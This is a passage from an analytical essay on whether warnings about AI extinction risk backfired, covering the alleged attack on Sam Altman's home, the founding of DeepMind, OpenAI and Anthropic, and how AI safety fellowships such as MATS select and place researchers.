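Keeping quiet would also have had drawbacks. If OpenAI had added the safeguards without explaining them, customers would have noticed the refusals and speculated about the reason, and the officials responsible for preventing an attack would have known less than the company did.

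### What novices could do with AI's help

The harm a warning could do depends partly on whether the people it attracts can succeed at what they attempt. In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and co-authors gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks, letting some use AI and limiting the others to the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

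If the two groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages correspond to four and five people. With so few people finishing, the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet to about six in favour of AI. If the true difference were about six points in favour of AI, then AI would have nearly doubled the novices' chance of finishing.

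The trial also used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. The trial is good evidence that those earlier models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about the models on sale in late 2026.

The study measured participants' ability and was not designed to test whether warnings attract people. The researchers recruited the participants and told them what to do, so none of them had to think of the project or want to carry it out. A warning could affect whether people do either, even if AI gave them no help in the laboratory. A warning affected al-Qaeda in this way when it took up an idea that it lacked the skill to carry out.

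Attracting more people is more dangerous when a larger share of them could succeed. Capability notices therefore become riskier as AI improves, which is also when defenders most need them.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The evidence about motive is much better in the best-known case of violence against an AI developer, because the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had talked to journalists less than three months earlier. Staff at Longview Investigations, who were reporting for a podcast about AI, noticed him on the Discord server of a protest group called Stop AI, where he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When a reporter asked what he meant, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson.

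In the interview, recorded in late January 2026, Moreno-Gama said he was drawn in mainly by the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy. Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Leahy is another prominent critic of the race to build AI. Moreno-Gama found their arguments sensible and worried that the other side mostly had no good answers. He had come to believe that AGI would probably end the human race, and that people would join together to stop it if they knew what he knew.

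So far, this is what campaigners hope a listener will conclude. But when Longview's host asked whether people should prevent extinction by any means necessary, Moreno-Gama paused for a long time and declined to comment. Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much difference, but he did not say that killing him would be wrong. He also said he disagreed with what Mangione did but found it interesting how many people had been able to excuse it.

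In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) swore that the document police found on the suspect after the attack had three parts. In the first, he claimed to have killed or tried to kill Altman and wrote that he must "lead by example" if he was to urge others to kill. The second was about the danger AI posed to humanity, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. The suspect had apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. Villalobos's affidavit includes only what she needed to justify an arrest, so it is a selection made for the prosecution.

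Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best", according to PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst of a mental health crisis*. At a bail hearing covered by Courthouse News, Ward said Moreno-Gama had no criminal history, had sought treatment for problems that included psychosis, and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. At the July hearing, ABC7 San Francisco reported, she said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, however, says he made a "targeted attack" on Altman, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

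The order of events makes it hard to blame either the warnings or the illness alone. He joined PauseAI's Discord server about two years before the attack and was already talking about violence by January, before he began seeing the psychiatrist. Longview's host thought he seemed earnest and cogent at the time. But people are often ill for months before they see a doctor, and a podcast host might not notice the signs during an interview.

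He had heard the warnings, since he named the people who gave them. They probably also led him to target OpenAI, because he would have had little reason to attack it if he had never heard that AI could cause extinction. It is much less clear that they made him violent. He was fascinated by how the public had responded to Thompson's killing, and his lawyer said he was losing touch with reality. Without the fear of AI, he might have hurt nobody, or he might have found another enemy. He told Longview that he had followed the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and then Bernie Sanders before he took up AI.

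He also may not have acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman they thought might be a co-conspirator. She had asked the attacker's hotel for a late checkout two days before the attack, which is weak evidence that she was involved.

### What the campaign groups did

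PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that Moreno-Gama had held no role in the group, attended none of its events and received no support from it. None of his messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group normally does with banned users, until others realised that investigators might need them.

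Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported one of those messages, from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." This looks sinister in hindsight, but campaigners write similar things to get people to attend a march. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that her group organises through channels separate from the server and vets volunteers partly to keep out people with extreme views.

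Stop AI's members break the law in their protests, but they say they're committed to nonviolence. According to the group, Moreno-Gama introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Somebody answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

PauseAI makes the same case as Transformer for peaceful organising, warning that the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman much the same. This is plausible, and most frightened people who join such groups presumably turn to peaceful activism, such as handing out leaflets. But Moreno-Gama had access to PauseAI's server for two years and still allegedly tried to kill someone. The groups' rules kept talk of violence off their forums, but Stop AI's rule also seems to have cut him off from people who might have argued with him or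 noticed he was getting worse.

A group that meets someone like this again could ban him and also keep his messages, have someone talk to him, and tell the police or the intended target if he seems serious. At least one person worried about extinction has already given this kind of warning. *You can't trust violence* describes how its writer phoned AI companies to alert their security teams to Sam Kirchner, a former leader of Stop AI.

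### Other threats and attacks

Kirchner co-founded Stop AI in 2024 with Guido Reichstadter, after Elmore had expelled them both from PauseAI for wanting to break the law in protests. Late in 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another leader, Matthew Hall, during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. One Friday that November, police received a call about a man allegedly threatening people near OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The company told employees to stay inside, and a member of its communications team wrote that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to them, according to a news report reposted as *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices following alleged threat*. Goldman reported that callers told the police Kirchner had threatened to murder people at several OpenAI offices. He disappeared and was still missing when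 she wrote in April 2026.

Kirchner's case may trouble campaigners more than Moreno-Gama's, because he was one of the movement's organisers. He had clearly absorbed the warnings about AI. But Stop AI says it removed him in 2025, no court has heard evidence about his motives, and most of what the public knows about his threats comes from other people.

Other violence connected with AI has no established link to warnings about extinction. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, someone in a car appeared to fire a shot at the house. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, but gives no motive. A few days before the attack, someone fired 13 bullets at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. According to Counter Extremism Project's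 *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, investigators reportedly found a note there that read "No Data Centers". Whoever wrote it may have been angry about data centres' noise or their use of electricity and water, and may never have thought about superintelligence.

People were attacking technology and its inventors long before the current alarm about AI. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, began his bombing campaign in 1978 (Lubrano, 2026, *A Silent Escalation*). Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, says that such extremists usually see all technology as a single machine that reduces people to cogs, and want to eradicate it. Their recent European targets have included Tesla, power supplies and arms factories. People with these beliefs already have a motive without hearing that AI might escape human control, although that warning may help them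 decide which technology to attack next.

Lubrano thinks anti-technology extremism has been growing quietly for about fifteen years and that the attack on Altman continued the trend. But nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of such attacks, and officials have often misclassified them. Even Kaczynski frequently appears in the records as an environmentalist. Without reliable counts, nobody can show whether attacks increased after the publicity of 2023, or what share of the attackers feared extinction.

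### Whether frightening language causes violence

After the attack, some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the alarm about AI, made this charge most fully, telling Goldman that nobody should be surprised if someone resorts to extreme action when Yudkowsky and others keep insisting that extinction is imminent. In her view, apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious people who want a purpose, even if the speaker never mentions violence.

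Moreno-Gama fits her description well, but so do many other young people who have watched the same videos and hurt nobody. If, say, a million people have heard these arguments and two of them became violent as a result, hearing the arguments raised a listener's chance of becoming violent by two in a million. That risk is small but not negligible, since a large enough audience will probably include someone unstable. It has to be weighed against whatever the other listeners do.

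People other than campaigners also give these warnings. Longview noted that Moreno-Gama's view of the danger was in line with what many leading researchers, and even some of the executives he allegedly threatened, have said in public. If PauseAI and Yudkowsky had kept silent, he could have heard much the same from the people building AI. Lozano and Oyekanmi reported that Altman wrote after the attack that fear about AI was justified, while asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

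Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a researcher on extremism, puts more of the blame on the industry's sales talk. He told a panel, The National (2026) reported, that "AI evangelism" inflames grievances because businessmen describe AI as inevitable and certain to change everything. This may make listeners feel desperate and easier for extremists to recruit. He and Weiss-Blatt could both be right, since a man could come to believe from the warnings that AI will kill him and from the industry that nothing lawful can stop it.

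Jordyn Abrams, of George Washington University's Program on Extremism, wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to base what they say on "facts and not fear". In *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence*, Abrams quotes Amodei's call for a sober and realistic discussion. This is good advice about exaggeration, but it is less helpful to someone who sincerely thinks that AI is likely to kill everyone, because even a calm statement of that view is terrifying.

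Such a speaker can still explain why private violence would make things worse. *You can't trust violence* says that the taunt that people who really feared extinction would be bombing AI companies comes mostly from outsiders, and that people worried about extinction are solidly against violence. The post also defends Yudkowsky's 2023 magazine article on the grounds that he was asking governments to enforce a law rather than inviting individuals to attack anyone. A frightened reader may miss that difference, so speakers would be wise to spell it out each time they talk about enforcement.

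Lubrano told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of groups like PauseAI. He compared their concerns to those of the Luddites, English textile workers who, he said, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. He therefore wants companies and governments to engage with peaceful critics. US agencies may be moving in another direction. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes documents that include warnings about online hostility to technology leaders. If officials treat everyone who fears AI as a potential attacker, they will make peaceful campaigning harder and may confirm what the violent few already believe.

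HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* argues that organisation usually prevents violence rather than causing it, but it considers the greater long-term threat to be an organised movement that turns scattered grievances into a fight against the whole system, as the anarchists did before they assassinated six heads of state in the late nineteenth century. Whether PauseAI and similar groups restrain their angriest members will depend on whether they keep expelling people who advocate violence, and on whether peaceful campaigning gets results before those members lose patience.

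## Whether warnings about AI helped create the companies that build it

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

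This was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky was warning that companies like Altman's would kill everyone. It also fitted Altman's opinion that the world is safer if AGI arrives early and gradually than late and suddenly, which would make speeding it up a public service. Yudkowsky blames Musk. He has written on Twitter that nothing else Musk does could make up for launching OpenAI, because it wrecked a growing spirit of cooperation and made AI a contest over who would control it. In this account, Musk made the fatal mistake by drawing the wrong conclusion from the warnings he heard. Altman and Yudkowsky both have reputations at stake, so neither is a reliable judge of how much Yudkowsky mattered.

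The founders' emails and interviews are good evidence of whether the warnings influenced them. Whether their companies then brought powerful AI closer depends on what Google, Facebook and chip makers would have done anyway, and whether the world is worse off depends on who would have led the industry instead.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg had the closest ties to Yudkowsky's circle. After finishing a doctorate on machine superintelligence in 2008, he won a $10,000 prize named after the Singularity Institute. The last topic listed in *Machine super intelligence 31st October* (2009), a notice for one of his public talks, is whether building such a machine is a good idea.

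Legg had become interested in AGI well before then. He told TIME that he was working as a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and first predicted an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. Kurzweil is an inventor who mostly looks forward to such AI, so at least one of DeepMind's founders came to believe AGI was coming partly because of an enthusiast.

Yudkowsky's help with money is easier to trace. A *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, says that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky there. Yudkowsky then introduced both men to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel, who had provided early funding for Yudkowsky's institute according to the New Statesman (2025), went on to back DeepMind too.

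This supports much of what Landau-Taylor says about DeepMind, but he goes further and claims that the company "relied on the Rationalists for its early funding". Thiel gave money to the Rationalists' best-known institute without sharing their fears, and he has since said that regulating AI hastens the antichrist. Landau-Taylor also describes Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and is a major donor to AI safety, as a critical early investor. Tallinn says he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

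Thiel does not seem to have invested because of a warning. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, on *LessWrong*, says Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few other people would. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Yudkowsky therefore helped DeepMind by introducing it to Thiel, which he could have done at any conference that brought rich futurists and ambitious programmers together, even if nobody there had mentioned extinction.

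Legg, however, knew about the danger. In a 2011 interview he named AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He also gave two reasons that help explain why he was building AI anyway. He thought nobody could make an AI safe without some idea of how it would work, and he expected people to take the risk seriously only as the technology advanced.

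He also thought awareness of the risk was too low, but called raising it a possible "double edged sword" because companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Four years later, Altman and Musk decided to compete with DeepMind.

### OpenAI

By 2015 both men had heard the warnings in detail. Each had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom that year. When Altman blogged about superhuman AI in February, he recommended the book and thanked Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for reading drafts.

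The Future of Life Institute had held its conference in Puerto Rico a month earlier. According to *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about this period, the conference brought Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher at Google, together with Yudkowsky, Soares, Bostrom and Musk. Landau-Taylor says it was the more immediate inspiration for OpenAI, where Sutskever became chief scientist.

He describes the institute less accurately, as an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy and created to popularise Yudkowsky's views. Tegmark, Tallinn and their co-founders also meant it to work on other dangers, including nuclear weapons, and Open Philanthropy's first grant came after the conference. The conference's open letter called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, but did not call for a slowdown. Musk, who had heard the warnings, promised $10 million for such research that month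 and helped to start an AI company before the end of the year.

On 25 May Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, might begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

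This is a very clear example of the move from the caution frame to the competition frame. Altman considered prevention, dismissed it as impossible, and went straight to the question of who should win.

In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. The warnings had made Altman want regulation as well as a laboratory. He was preparing a public letter on regulation, but he proposed to release it only once the laboratory was under way. Musk agreed to everything.

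Fear of Google was a large part of why OpenAI was founded. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough and called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans over machines. The *LessWrong* *Book review* says Hassabis was angry that Musk had used a meeting about safety at DeepMind to launch a rival. In February 2016, Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

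Personal ambition may explain as much as fear does. In September 2017, Sutskever and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that the company's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create one, and objected that his own terms for a new company would let him become a dictator if he chose. In the same email, they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Even if Page had feared AI as much as Musk did, Musk might still have found a reason to object to Google building it.

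In January 2016, within weeks of OpenAI's launch, a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away, as the founders had been promising in interviews, might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything would help with recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". The warning seems at least to have prompted the founders to spell out a plan for secrecy, though secrecy also helps a company stay ahead of its competitors.

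The public can read these messages because Musk sued OpenAI and some of them became court exhibits. OpenAI (2024) published others to support its claim that Musk had himself wanted to make it a for-profit company. Both sides chose material that helped them, and many passages remain blacked out. The case went to trial in 2026, but the verdict was based on the time limit for suing and did not settle why anyone had founded OpenAI. The emails are still better evidence than the participants' later recollections, because in 2015 nobody knew that the company would succeed or that they would end up in court over it.

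Transformer says the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI. The emails suggest a slightly weaker influence. Altman had absorbed that literature, and it probably convinced him the stakes were enormous, but he presented the project to Musk as a way to beat Google.

### The 2017 grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which was already funding research into the dangers of AI, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Landau-Taylor lists this grant among the ways the movement hurt its own cause and says that Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board in return, which Open Philanthropy's announcement of the grant confirms. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from having a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance, rather than from the research it funded. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked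 at OpenAI.

The grant was significant at the time. OpenAI has said that as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant came to roughly a fifth of the total. In a July 2017 memo that OpenAI released, Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips used to train most modern AI. He put the cost at no more than about $18 million over the next year. One year's share of the grant would have covered more than half of that.

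Two years later, Microsoft invested $1 billion, far more than the grant. The grant might still have mattered if OpenAI would otherwise have run short of money before Microsoft invested, but Microsoft was interested as early as September 2016, when it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million in exchange for help testing and promoting its products.

The board seat did not give safety advocates lasting control. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors did not say they had acted over a safety risk, so Landau-Taylor is too confident in attributing the dismissal to "AI Doomers". But Altman's return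 showed that investors and employees could overrule a board that was supposed to put humanity first.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei had been its vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei had overseen safety and policy. They left around the end of 2020 with several colleagues, including some who had led the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model.

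Dario Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that he and his co-founders had shared two beliefs. One was that AI models would keep getting better, almost without end, if companies trained them with more computing power. The other was that more computing power would not be enough, because somebody also had to give the models good values and make them safe. The founders had thus accepted both claims that warnings about AI contain, and they started a company that acted on them.

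In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that he had left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling products. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Landau-Taylor writes that the Amodeis justified the move by citing Rationalist ideas about alignment. Safety was one of their stated reasons, but much of Amodei's own explanation is about trust and a bet on bigger models.

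His account is also self-interested. Anthropic sells its models partly on their safety, so it benefits if customers believe its founders left on principle. However, the founders' choices fit the account reasonably well. The company finished a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and said it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

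Anthropic's caution probably delayed the public race by a few months before a competitor started it. According to press reports, Anthropic soon told potential investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

### Whether AI would have come anyway

The warnings clearly influenced two of these companies. It is less clear whether they made powerful AI arrive sooner, because several other things were also speeding up its development.

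Computer games helped AI a great deal by creating a market for GPUs, which turned out to be good for training neural networks, the programs behind today's AI. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and their professor, Geoffrey Hinton, trained a network on two gaming GPUs and entered it in an image recognition contest. It got about 15% of the images wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Google hired all three the next year. None of this depended on worries about superintelligence, and Hinton did not become a prominent critic until ten years later.

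In the 2017 memo, Sutskever wrote that neural networks were among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, and that they had been right all along but needed modern hardware. He estimated that Google Brain, a research team Google had started in 2011, had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He was guessing about rivals and trying to persuade Musk to find more money, but even if his estimates were several times too high, most of the GPUs belonged to companies that owed little to the warnings.

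Those companies were also paying researchers large sums. In early 2016 Brockman told Musk that one recruit had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and that another was earning $800,000 there. Google and Facebook wanted better advertising, search and translation, and AI helped with all three. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which they first tested on translation.

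So the world would very likely have built powerful AI even if people had stayed silent about its risks. But a company can have the means to build it without committing to it. Google had built capable chatbots by 2021 but kept them from the public, partly because they might say something offensive or false. It announced a rival to ChatGPT only in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI had shown how many people wanted one. The *LessWrong* *Book review* also says that DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much models would improve by getting larger, and fell behind for a while. OpenAI committed to larger models sooner, and several of Anthropic's future founders did the work.

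OpenAI probably brought the present race forward. Suppose it did so by two years, and there was an even chance that Altman and Musk would have started a similar company if nobody had warned them about AI. The warnings would then be responsible for one year on average. If another laboratory would have made the same bet six months after OpenAI, the race came only six months early, and the warnings would be responsible for three months on average. These numbers are only illustrations, but the answer depends mostly on how far behind the next company was, which nobody can observe.

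DeepMind's history makes the influence of these warnings harder to judge. Musk and Altman might have feared Google less if it had not bought DeepMind, and DeepMind might have started late or not at all without Thiel. In that case, Yudkowsky's introduction in 2010 influenced what followed. But a longer chain of events has more points at which someone else could have done the same thing. Hassabis could have found another investor, and Google Brain alone could have alarmed Musk.

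For the same reason, the cases Landau-Taylor describes of warnings backfiring are not separate pieces of evidence. Anthropic would probably not exist without OpenAI, so a critic who blames the warnings for both is largely counting one decision twice. Landau-Taylor also treats the people involved as one movement, which a reader of his essay objected to. Thiel wanted a contrarian investment, Musk wanted to stop Google, and Karnofsky wanted a seat on a board. Without the warnings, some of them would have changed their plans much more than others.

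### Whether the outcome was worse

A company that starts earlier because of a warning may still leave the world safer, if it behaves better than the company that would otherwise have led. Defenders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic say this is what happened. All three have employed people to study how to control very powerful AI when few university departments would. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Legg and Dario Amodei, published a method for training an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

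If nobody had warned these founders, Google and Facebook would probably have led the field. Page reportedly looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing and the best winning, and Zuckerberg dismissed talk of doomsday as irresponsible. Neither seems likely to have signed that statement in 2023, and legislators might have taken Hinton less seriously if every major company had contradicted him.

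Some of the safety research made language models much easier to sell as well as better behaved. OpenAI used the training method from 2017 to make its models follow instructions, which was a large part of why ChatGPT was pleasant enough for millions of people to use. The method therefore probably helped start the rush into AI that followed.

The rivalry among the companies is the better argument that the warnings did harm. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI so that Google would not win. The Amodeis left OpenAI to build the same technology in their own way. By OpenAI's account, Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a pause. These founders could all say that AI was dangerous and that the people already working on it couldn't be trusted with it, but each new company added a competitor to the race they were worried about.

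The competition began before OpenAI announced itself. On the morning of 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired. He asked to raise the new hires' pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. Yudkowsky may exaggerate how much cooperation there was to destroy, since Google and Facebook were already bidding against each other for researchers. But OpenAI's founders set out to remove the comfortable advantage that lets a single leader delay a product for safety tests.

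Some people in the field now regret supporting these companies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with AI safety experts, reports that one of the mistakes interviewees mentioned most often was backing the leading companies and so encouraging a race, though there was no consensus. Others could answer with Legg's argument that safety researchers need something concrete to study, which would make an extra year with GPT-3 worth more than several extra years of theory. Yudkowsky thought the theory was far behind and that researchers needed as much time as possible to work on it.

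If Legg is right about safety research, the warnings may have done more good than harm even if they sped up AI by a year or two. If Yudkowsky is right, even a few months were a serious loss. The founding histories don't show which of them is right, because they disagree about what it takes to make AI safe.

The histories are evidence against Karnofsky's hope that a fuller explanation of the danger would restrain builders. Legg thought there might be a 50% chance of extinction and kept building. Altman had read Bostrom's book and asked the head of MIRI to comment on his drafts. Both seem to have understood the danger, but Altman, at least, did not believe anyone could stop the technology. In 2015 almost nobody gave him reason to think otherwise. The best-known open letter asked for more research, and there was no serious campaign for a treaty.

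## Whom field-building recruits and who pays for it

Altman and the Amodeis needed only a few dozen colleagues to start their companies. Field-building now trains many more people than that. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, many of them with skills that OpenAI or Anthropic would pay for. Some applicants may never have cared about safety. Others may care a great deal and still end up making AI more powerful, because those are the jobs available or because their employer moves them to different work.

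### How a fellowship chooses people

MATS, one of the best-documented programmes, places about 120 fellows at a time with research mentors. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertised 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or online, with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, and free housing, meals and travel. Some mentors work at charities and government institutes, and others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

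About 2,200 people applied for that summer, and MATS made about 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants. A language model removed those who clearly fell short and then graded the rest. The roughly 600 who passed this stage could apply to particular mentors, who ranked them.

For applicants who wanted to run experiments on AI systems, research skill made up 50% of the score, technical skill 35% and soft skills 15%. Half of the technical score was for machine-learning engineering, which AI companies also want. Applicants described their motivation at the start, and mentors may have considered it, but it was not scored separately. An able engineer who mainly wanted a job at OpenAI could therefore have scored as well as one who feared human extinction.

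The stipend alone would hardly tempt a careerist, since AI companies pay engineers far more, but the contacts might. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. A careerist can use all of these as easily as a sincere safety researcher can.

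Many people join AI companies to do safety research, though, so wanting to work at one is not a sign of bad faith. A place at MATS also doesn't guarantee a job there. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed 36 fellows who had stayed on for extra months of research. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and did. Within five months, 61% of the 36 were working full-time on AI safety, many of them independently or in doctoral programmes.

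### Where the fellows go

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* covers 72 people, 46% of those who took part in the first four programmes. In 2024, 49% of them were working on AI alignment or control and another 29% were researching alignment independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities (making models more powerful). People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer such a survey, so the true share working on capabilities may well be higher.

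MATS now says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Its 2025 survey had 123 self-selected respondents, and MATS warns that they were disproportionately engaged and successful alumni. The written summary puts the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more, while the accompanying table puts it at 83–100%, depending on the cohort. The gap suggests that the survey's analysts had not settled on what counts as a safety organisation.

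One researcher compiled the public profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including several in AI policy and one in journalism. He estimated that about 30 of them, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. Including those teams would raise the figure. The estimate is rough because he worked quickly, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and had no formal definition of safety work.

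Job titles also don't settle whether someone works on safety or capabilities. MATS lists three alumni who said they worked on capabilities. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third was working on start-ups meant to improve safety. A model gets most of its ability from pretraining, the stage at which it learns from enormous amounts of text. The person who does both alignment and pretraining could reasonably report working on either safety or capabilities. Someone on an alignment team may be doing research that also makes the product easier to sell.

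It would be more informative to ask what the company would lose if the person left. If its next model would be weaker but no less safe, the job is capabilities work, whatever its title. Outsiders can seldom find this out, and for many jobs the model would be both weaker and less safe.

### How many defections a programme can afford

A MATS staff member estimates that eight alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. If all alumni did one or the other, about 11% would be working on capabilities, far more than the 1.4% in the earlier survey. But he thinks a programme could do as much good as harm with as few as one new safety researcher for every 100 new capabilities researchers, because so few people work on safety.

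One defender of MATS illustrates the reasoning with made-up numbers. If the world had 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that added 500 to each group would increase the number of safety researchers by 50% and the number of capabilities researchers by only 5%, even though half of its graduates had gone into capabilities work instead of safety.

This works if what matters is how the two groups compare in size. It works less well if safety researchers mainly need time, because a 5% larger capabilities workforce may bring dangerous AI sooner. Let *s* be the good that an average safety researcher does, and *c* the harm that an average capabilities researcher does. At 8 to 1, the programme does more good than harm as long as

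8*s* > *c*.

So each defector would have to do more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. Some could, because a few capabilities researchers matter enormously, as the history of OpenAI shows. Another participant in the discussion raised the deeper objection that safety research that only makes today's models reliable enough to sell may speed up AI without helping anyone control a much more capable system. In that case, some of the people whom MATS counts as successes should be counted with the defectors.

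### Whether the programmes made the difference

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, and fellowships run by Anthropic and by the policy group Horizon. None had published results for a comparison group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave the full cost of each success. BlueDot, which had raised $35 million, said 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not say what those roles were or how many graduates it had counted.

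There is no comparison group, so nobody knows where MATS alumni would have gone otherwise. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might have entered the field anyway. An employer might also have filled the same job with someone just as good, in which case the placement only changed who got it. Graduates who join capabilities teams might have done so without MATS too, so critics cannot blame the programme for every such move.

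The auditor suggested comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. The two groups should be very similar, since selectors cannot judge promise precisely. When a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and re-rated them later, the average barely changed, but individual ratings often shifted by a point or more on a ten-point scale. One of the two who did best was first rated "below average". The comparison could use the application scores that programmes already hold and public profiles, which show where most people work.

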